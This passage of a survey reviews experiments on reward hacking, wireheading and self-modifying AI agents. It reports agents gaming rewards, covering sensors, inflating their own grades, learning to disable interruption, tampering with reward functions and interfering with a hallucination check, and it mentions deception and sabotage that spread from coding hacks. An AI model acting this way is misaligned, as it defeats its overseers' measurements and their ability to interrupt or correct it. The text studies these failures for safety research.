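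That is harder than it sounds, because the new version will also make choices that the old version has not examined. Let *T* be the system of axioms and rules in which the agent proves things. Suppose it takes an action only when *T* proves the action safe, and it considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule. The agent cannot list everything the successor will do, since the successor is useful partly because it can find actions that the agent would miss. The natural argument is that the successor will act only on proofs in *T*, and that whatever *T* proves safe really is safe. To use this argument, the agent must be able to prove, for each possible action *b*,

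$$\text{if } T \text{ proves that } b \text{ is safe, then } b \text{ is safe}$$

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out in general. It applies to any consistent system with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. If such a system can prove "if *S* is provable in this system, then *S* is true", it can already prove *S*. The agent can therefore establish the line above only for actions that it can already prove safe. If it could establish the line for every statement, it could prove false statements such as 0 = 1.

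Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. An agent can avoid it for a while by building successors with weaker axioms. In a series of systems that begins with *T*<sub>0</sub>, each system *T*<sub>*n*+1</sub> adds to *T*<sub>*n*</sub> the axiom that everything *T*<sub>*n*</sub> proves is true. An agent that uses *T*<sub>10</sub> can trust a successor that uses *T*<sub>9</sub>, which can trust one that uses *T*<sub>8</sub>, and so on. After ten replacements, the agent uses *T*<sub>0</sub> and can't approve another successor in this way. Each successor can also prove less than the one before it, although the purpose was self-improvement.

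The obstacle still allows some changes. An agent can approve a successor if it can check the successor's possible actions one by one, and Fallenstein and Soares show that their agent can justify minor modifications under certain assumptions about the outside world. The obstacle is also consistent with Theorem 16, because the realistic agent in that theorem has the correct expected value of every change and never has to derive it from axioms.

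An agent could also accept strong evidence instead of proof, as people do when they trust their own future judgement. Researchers have built coding agents that work this way, rewriting their own programs and then testing the results. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, but any change an agent approves may be a mistake. If each change has a 1% chance of being a harmful mistake, an agent has about a 37% chance of making 100 changes without one.

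### Small errors that grow

Theorem 16's reassuring result holds only for an agent that always chooses the best option. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak showed that the performance of agents with limited rationality can deteriorate exponentially when they can modify themselves.

Discounting helps explain how this can happen. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 evaluates changes correctly but does not reject those that lower its expected total by 0.01 or less, out of a maximum of 10. It considers successors that behave perfectly for some time and then make one bad choice.

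| Steps before the bad choice | Largest loss at that step that the agent accepts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 0.68 |
| 66 | All utility from then on |

The loss the agent will accept grows by a ninth with each step of delay. Everything after the sixty-sixth step is worth less than 0.01 to the agent today, so it may install a successor that will do nothing useful after that step.

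An agent that had the same tolerance but could not change its policy would do much better. It would choose again at every step, and a disaster 66 steps away would eventually become near enough to avoid. Losing up to 0.01 at each step cannot reduce its total by more than 0.1. The self-modifying agent loses this protection because, by the time the disaster is near, the program that would have avoided it is no longer running.

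The agent in this example is willing to accept a successor that sacrifices the distant future, but nothing in the example makes such a successor likely. Whether the agent accepts one depends on which successors its search finds. A search that rewards early results would tend to find successors of this kind, because they can do slightly better now.

A chain of oracles can deteriorate through repeated approvals even without discounting. Suppose the engineers accept each new oracle if its score on a safety test is at least 98% of the previous one's. After ten replacements, the score could have fallen to 82% of the original. If they instead require 98% of the first oracle's score every time, the tenth replacement has to meet the same standard as the first. This prevents the decline from accumulating in whatever the test measures, but the engineers would still have to write a test that a more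 capable oracle could not pass for the wrong reasons.

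## Tests of these predictions in working systems

AIXI's rule maximises reward, but most trained systems contain no such rule. Their developers use reward to adjust a neural network, and the finished network may never receive the reward as an input. Alex Turner therefore argues that trained systems do not optimise reward. If he is right, a theorem about AIXI may not apply to trained systems, and a trained system that earns reward by cheating may not be seeking reward.

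### What reward does during training

REINFORCE is one of the simplest training methods for such networks. When the network takes action *a* in situation *s* and earns reward *r*, the method changes the network's parameters θ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*) is the probability the network gave the action, and the gradient ∇ is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest. The step size is η, and *b* is a baseline, usually an average of recent rewards. If the baseline is 0.4, an action that earns 1 becomes more likely and an action that earns 0.1 becomes less likely. The reward affects only the size and sign of the change.

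Turner's example is a robot that puts rubbish in a bin while a person rewards it by pressing a button. Training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded actions, such as recognising rubbish and carrying it to the bin. If the robot never pressed the button during training, training has not made pressing it more likely. The robot may later work out what the button does and still have no reason to press it. It may even have a reason not to, since the reward would train it to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish.

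Training selects networks that get high reward, but it need not produce networks that pursue reward, because it also favours anything that accompanies reward during training. For example, if the rewarded goal is always the only red object in the room, training also favours networks that go to red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for having children, but many people use contraception.

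Turner made the argument about model-free methods, which adjust behaviour directly without searching through a model of the world. He accepts that AIXI would seize its reward. According to the online discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern disagreed with him about how far the argument extends, because he thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The person who opened the discussion asked for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter.

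The objection is also weaker for language models. They are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already produce plans to obtain it, and reinforcement learning can strengthen those plans. Turner has since accepted this point, though he still expects that ordinary training will not produce systems that mainly seek reward.

A system passes his test for reward seeking if it reliably chooses reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. A high score is not enough to pass, and neither is cheating, because a system can learn a rewarded trick as a habit.

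### Task, measurement and self

The experiments concern three kinds of behaviour, which call for different remedies.

| Behaviour | Example | What designers would have to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a badly specified task | A boat collects points by circling one marker and never finishes the race | The definition of success |
| Altering the measurement | A cleaning robot covers its dirt sensor | The agent's access to the sensor or score |
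| Altering itself | A program disables part of its own decision-making | How the agent predicts its later behaviour |

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, conjecture that every conflict between an agent's goals and its designers' goals is a case of either a badly specified reward or wireheading. In practice the two can be hard to separate. A robot hand trained to grasp objects learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* lists this as a loophole in the reward, but the hand also controlled what the camera could see.

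### Planners with a tile that rewrites their senses

The earliest of these tests used approximations of AIXI, so Turner's objection does not apply to them. Aslanides placed one of these planners in a maze with a hidden reward dispenser. One blue tile altered the agent's sensors so that every later percept contained a reward of about 10<sup>16</sup>, the largest whole number the programming language could safely represent.

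The agent looked six steps ahead. It searched for the dispenser normally until the blue tile came within six steps, then went straight to the tile. After that, every action earned the same enormous reward, so the agent had no reason to prefer one and stopped doing anything useful.

This confirms the arithmetic of the delusion box in a running program, but the test was easy. The tile offered far more reward than anything else in the maze, and nobody there could switch the agent off for using it. The demonstration therefore does not show how an agent weighs a modest gain against a risk of being caught.

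Majha and colleagues built three more versions of the tile. They drew causal influence diagrams of an agent whose designers had placed some of its parts in the world, and used the diagrams to predict which parts the agent would interfere with.

| What the tile changes | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|
| The reward signal | Each reward arrives as the largest possible number |
| The reward function | Every state of the world counts as the best one |
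| The observations | The agent appears to be surrounded by gold |
| The process that produces observations | Every location looks as if it contains gold |

In mazes from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20 squares, the planners used all four kinds of tile. They sometimes failed to use them when they had little computing power, but did so consistently once Majha and colleagues set a long enough planning horizon. Armstrong's block-pushing robot had also needed a deeper search to find its deceptive plan.

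The version that changes the reward function comes closest to the hedonistic agent in Theorem 14, which scores the future with the utility function it will have then. Majha and colleagues did not run an agent that keeps judging by its present function. Such an agent should leave that tile alone. The diagrams also predict that an agent will ignore its observations if its reward does not depend on them. In all four demonstrations, the diagrams predict that the agent will interfere, so the demonstrations do not test whether the diagrams correctly predict when an agent will not.

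Majha and colleagues describe two further kinds of interference that they did not simulate. Both involve agents whose reward depends on their beliefs, as Hibbard had proposed. A cleaning robot that can edit its own memory could insert the belief that the room is clean. It could also replace the program that updates its beliefs with one that treats every observation as evidence of a clean room. Majha and colleagues leave open whether correct Bayesian updating would remove the incentive to do this.

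### Learning agents that never plan

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested trained networks on similar problems in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Each small grid had a reward that the agent received and a separate performance score that it never saw. The team trained two model-free algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each task. They repeated the training 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because training was unstable.

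In a boat race, the agent earned 3 points whenever it entered an arrow square in the clockwise direction. It could earn exactly as much by stepping back and forth over one arrow as by going around the track, and both algorithms learned to step back and forth. Each crossing was recorded correctly, but the task was badly specified because earning points did not require completing a lap.

In another grid, the agent had to water tomatoes, each of which had a 3% chance of drying out at every step. Its reward was the number of tomatoes that looked watered. If the agent stepped into a square containing a bucket, every tomato looked watered. Both algorithms learned to step into that square and let the tomatoes dry out.

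The bucket is a delusion box, but neither algorithm had to recognise it as one to learn to use it. During training, each agent sometimes stepped into the square by accident, the reward rose, and the update made that step more likely. Leike and colleagues point out that the agent could not tell the bucket from a sprinkler that really watered every plant. The result supports the prediction that reinforcement learning agents learn to interfere with measurements when they can discover how by trial. It does not meet Turner's test, since a habit of walking to one square explains the behaviour just as well as a desire for reward.

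### Whisky and gold

"AI Safety Gridworlds" tests self-modification in an environment with a gold coin worth 50 points, which ends the episode, and a flask of whisky worth 5. Every step costs 1 point, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. If the agent drinks the whisky, it takes random actions 90% of the time afterward, so it will probably wander for a long time before it reaches the gold.

The result depended on the learning rule. Both rules estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and move the estimate towards a target:

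$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Q-learning:}\quad & r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')\\
\text{Sarsa:}\quad & r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')
\end{aligned}
$$

Here *s*′ is the next situation. Q-learning assumes the agent will then take the best available action, while Sarsa uses *a*′, the action the agent actually takes.

Suppose the gold is ten steps away through the whisky and twelve steps away around it, and that an agent that has drunk the whisky takes 60 steps in all to reach the gold. If we ignore discounting and ordinary exploration, the two rules would value the routes as follows.

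| Route | Value according to Q-learning | Value according to Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Around the whisky | 50 − 12 = 38 | 38 |
| Through the whisky | 5 + 50 − 10 = 45 | 5 + 50 − 60 = −5 |

Rainbow drank the whisky when it used its usual Q-learning rule, but it learned to walk around the whisky when Leike and colleagues gave it the Sarsa rule. Like the ignorant agent in Theorem 15, Q-learning wrongly assumes that the agent's present policy will stay in control after the agent has damaged itself. Sarsa learns from how the agent actually behaves, much as the realistic agent in Theorem 16 predicts how it will actually behave.

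The parallel also holds for interruption. In another grid, the shortest route to the goal passes through a square where the agent has a 50% chance of having to stop for the rest of the episode. A button off that route disables the interruption. A2C, which like Sarsa learns from its actual behaviour, learned to press the button. Rainbow with Q-learning did not, once the researchers made it record the action it was forced to take instead of the one it had chosen. So the same rule that led Rainbow to damage itself also kept it from learning to avoid interruption. Designers want an agent that avoids damaging itself but does not avoid being interrupted, and neither rule produces one.

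These results depend on details. Leike and colleagues report that Rainbow quickly learns to avoid the whisky if its updates use the rewards from three steps instead of one. The whisky also changes only one number in the agent's program, and the environment restores that number before the next episode. An agent can therefore drink many times while it learns, but it could not learn this way from an accident that destroyed it.

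### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting, in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave language models direct control of their reward. They begin with a short proof. Suppose one action always produces a reward of 1, while honest work produces an average of at most *r*<sub>task</sub>. The action that produces the certain reward then beats any honest action by at least

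$$1 - r_{\text{task}}$$

whatever the discount factor. If honest work earns 0.2, the advantage is at least 0.8. The proof assumes that the action is always available and never stops working, so there is nobody to notice the cheating and intervene.

A model that grades itself satisfies this assumption by design. Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two fairly small models, with REINFORCE for 500 rounds on 100 examples. The tasks were to judge whether film reviews were positive, to do single-digit arithmetic, and to summarise news articles in one sentence. The researchers compared three arrangements:

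- **Control:** The model answers, and an outside measure of accuracy sets the reward.
- **Honest:** The model also grades its own answer, but the outside measure still sets the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** The model's own grade is the reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. Under Control, both were about 0.20. The average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 under Selfgrade and by about 0.55 under Honest. The models therefore overrated their summaries even when the grade did not count as reward, and making it count added roughly 0.37 to the gap. Honest and Selfgrade use the same prompts, so this difference is good evidence that control of the reward caused the extra inflation.

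The drop in accuracy is less informative because, under Selfgrade, the reward does not depend on whether the answer is right, so training does not favor correct answers. The method also applies each update to both the answer and the grade, so a bad summary becomes more likely if the model happened to give it a high grade. Mistral still answered about 75% of arithmetic questions correctly while inflating its grades.

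Africa and Ting found much less inflation on film reviews, about 0.20, and suggest that models inflate most when a task is ambiguous. Part of this pattern follows from how they measure inflation. No grade can exceed 1, so a model that is right 75% of the time can inflate its average grade by at most 0.25, while a model that scores 0.05 can inflate it by 0.95. Some of the apparent overconfidence on summaries may also come from their accuracy measure, which counts words shared with a reference summary and so gives a low score to a good summary in different words.

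The experiment shows that training can teach a model to report whatever grade is rewarded. It leaves Turner's question open because a model that has learned to write "1" after every answer behaves the same as one that seeks reward. To distinguish them, researchers could tell the trained model that a different action now controls the reward. A reward seeker would switch to the new action instead of continuing to write "1" out of habit.

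Africa and Ting acknowledge that they tested only small models and a very simple form of cheating. They recommend separating the grade from the reward but do not expect this to be enough for a model that understands its situation. Such a model might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it, even when the grades don't affect its reward.

### Cheating by more capable models

In an earlier Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a version of Claude on tasks that allowed increasingly serious forms of cheating, then tested whether it would change its own reward function. It did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. The model had not been rewarded for this, so even a few cases show that milder cheating can lead to tampering. But the rate was very low for a model whose training had encouraged cheating, whereas an AIXI with the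 same access would have tampered whenever it expected to gain by it.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a paper on reward hacking in the kind of training it uses for its products. Researchers first gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, and the model learned to use these methods during reinforcement learning. It also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage work in unrelated tests. The theory of reward maximisers does not predict this spread, because an agent that only maximises reward has no reason to cause harm that earns it nothing. Since the documents described the methods, the result is weak evidence about how often models discover such tricks unaided.

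Cheating can also make it hard to measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. That gap is larger than most differences between successive models. In August 2026, METR also reported that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to focus mainly on how the scorer worked.

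None of this establishes that these models pursue reward for its own sake. A model may study a scorer because its goal is a high score, because it has learned that tests contain shortcuts, or because it interprets its assigned task as passing the test. A written explanation from the model does not settle which reason applies, since "to get a higher reward" can be a loose way of saying "to do well".

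### A coding agent that edits its own code

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that gives it tools and instructions. The agent may change the program but not the language model.

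In each round, the system does the following:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

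After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in a sample from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, compared with 20% for the original agent. It had gained more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The Polyglot result is an example of the overrating that a wide search produces. On the 50 problems that the system used to compare agents and guide its search, the best agent scored 38.0%, but on the full benchmark it scored only 30.7%. The original agent scored about 14% on both. The measured gain was therefore almost a third smaller on the full benchmark, at 16.5 percentage points instead of 24.

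Most of the improvement was still real, and other tests support this. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark the search had not used to select it. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its language model, the agent solved 59.5% of a set of SWE-bench problems, while the original program solved 19.0% with the same model. An agent that had only learned to exploit one benchmark's scoring would probably not have improved so much elsewhere.

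The archive protects the system from its own bad changes. When Zhang and colleagues removed it and always modified the latest working agent, one poor change made later improvements harder. With the archive, two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their parents, and the search recovered from both drops. An agent that damages its ability to edit code never enters the archive, so the system does not rely on agents to predict such damage.

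The researchers also kept the archive and the rule for choosing parents out of the agents' reach. By about 1983, programmers had learned the value of such a barrier from Eurisko, a program that evolved its own rules of thumb. Eurisko gave its highest score to a rule that only credited itself with other rules' successes. The programmers fixed this by moving part of the code to a section the rules could not change.

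Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. They also used the system to try to reduce hallucination, in which a language model presents invented information as fact. One agent reportedly raised its score by interfering with the check meant to detect hallucinations in its output. If so, the loop selected a change to the measurement because the loop rewarded the measured result. This could happen without the language model wanting reward, and the model stayed the same throughout.

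Later systems have fewer fixed parts. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and the Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how promising an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a problem. A system that controls its own improvement procedure may improve faster, but a bad change can then also affect how it judges later changes.

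### Predictions that remain untested

Experiments on planners and trained networks have tested the prediction that agents will alter a measurement when this raises their reward. Whisky and gold tests the prediction that an agent can harm itself if it ignores how a modification will change its later choices. The evidence is much weaker for the claim that a reward maximiser will defend its reward channel against people over a long period. The closest result is A2C's use of the button, but the agent only had to step on one square, and nobody tried to stop it.

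The experiments also don't test the predicted effect of negative rewards on an agent's willingness to die. Leike and colleagues subtract a point for every step, which similarly gives their agents a reason to finish sooner, but those agents usually finish by reaching a goal worth 50 points. A better test would let agents end the interaction for a reward of zero, and compare their behavior when the same set of rewards is shifted above and below zero. The experiments don't test the Löbian obstacle either, because the Darwin Gödel Machine accepts changes without proofs.

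These experiments don't test the anvil problem. They let an agent recover in the next episode, or replace a broken program with another from the archive, so no agent has to anticipate an accident it can never learn from. Researchers could train an agent with minor damage that they always repair, then give it one chance to damage itself permanently. If it avoided doing so, that would support Hutter's expectation that experience can protect an agent in practice.
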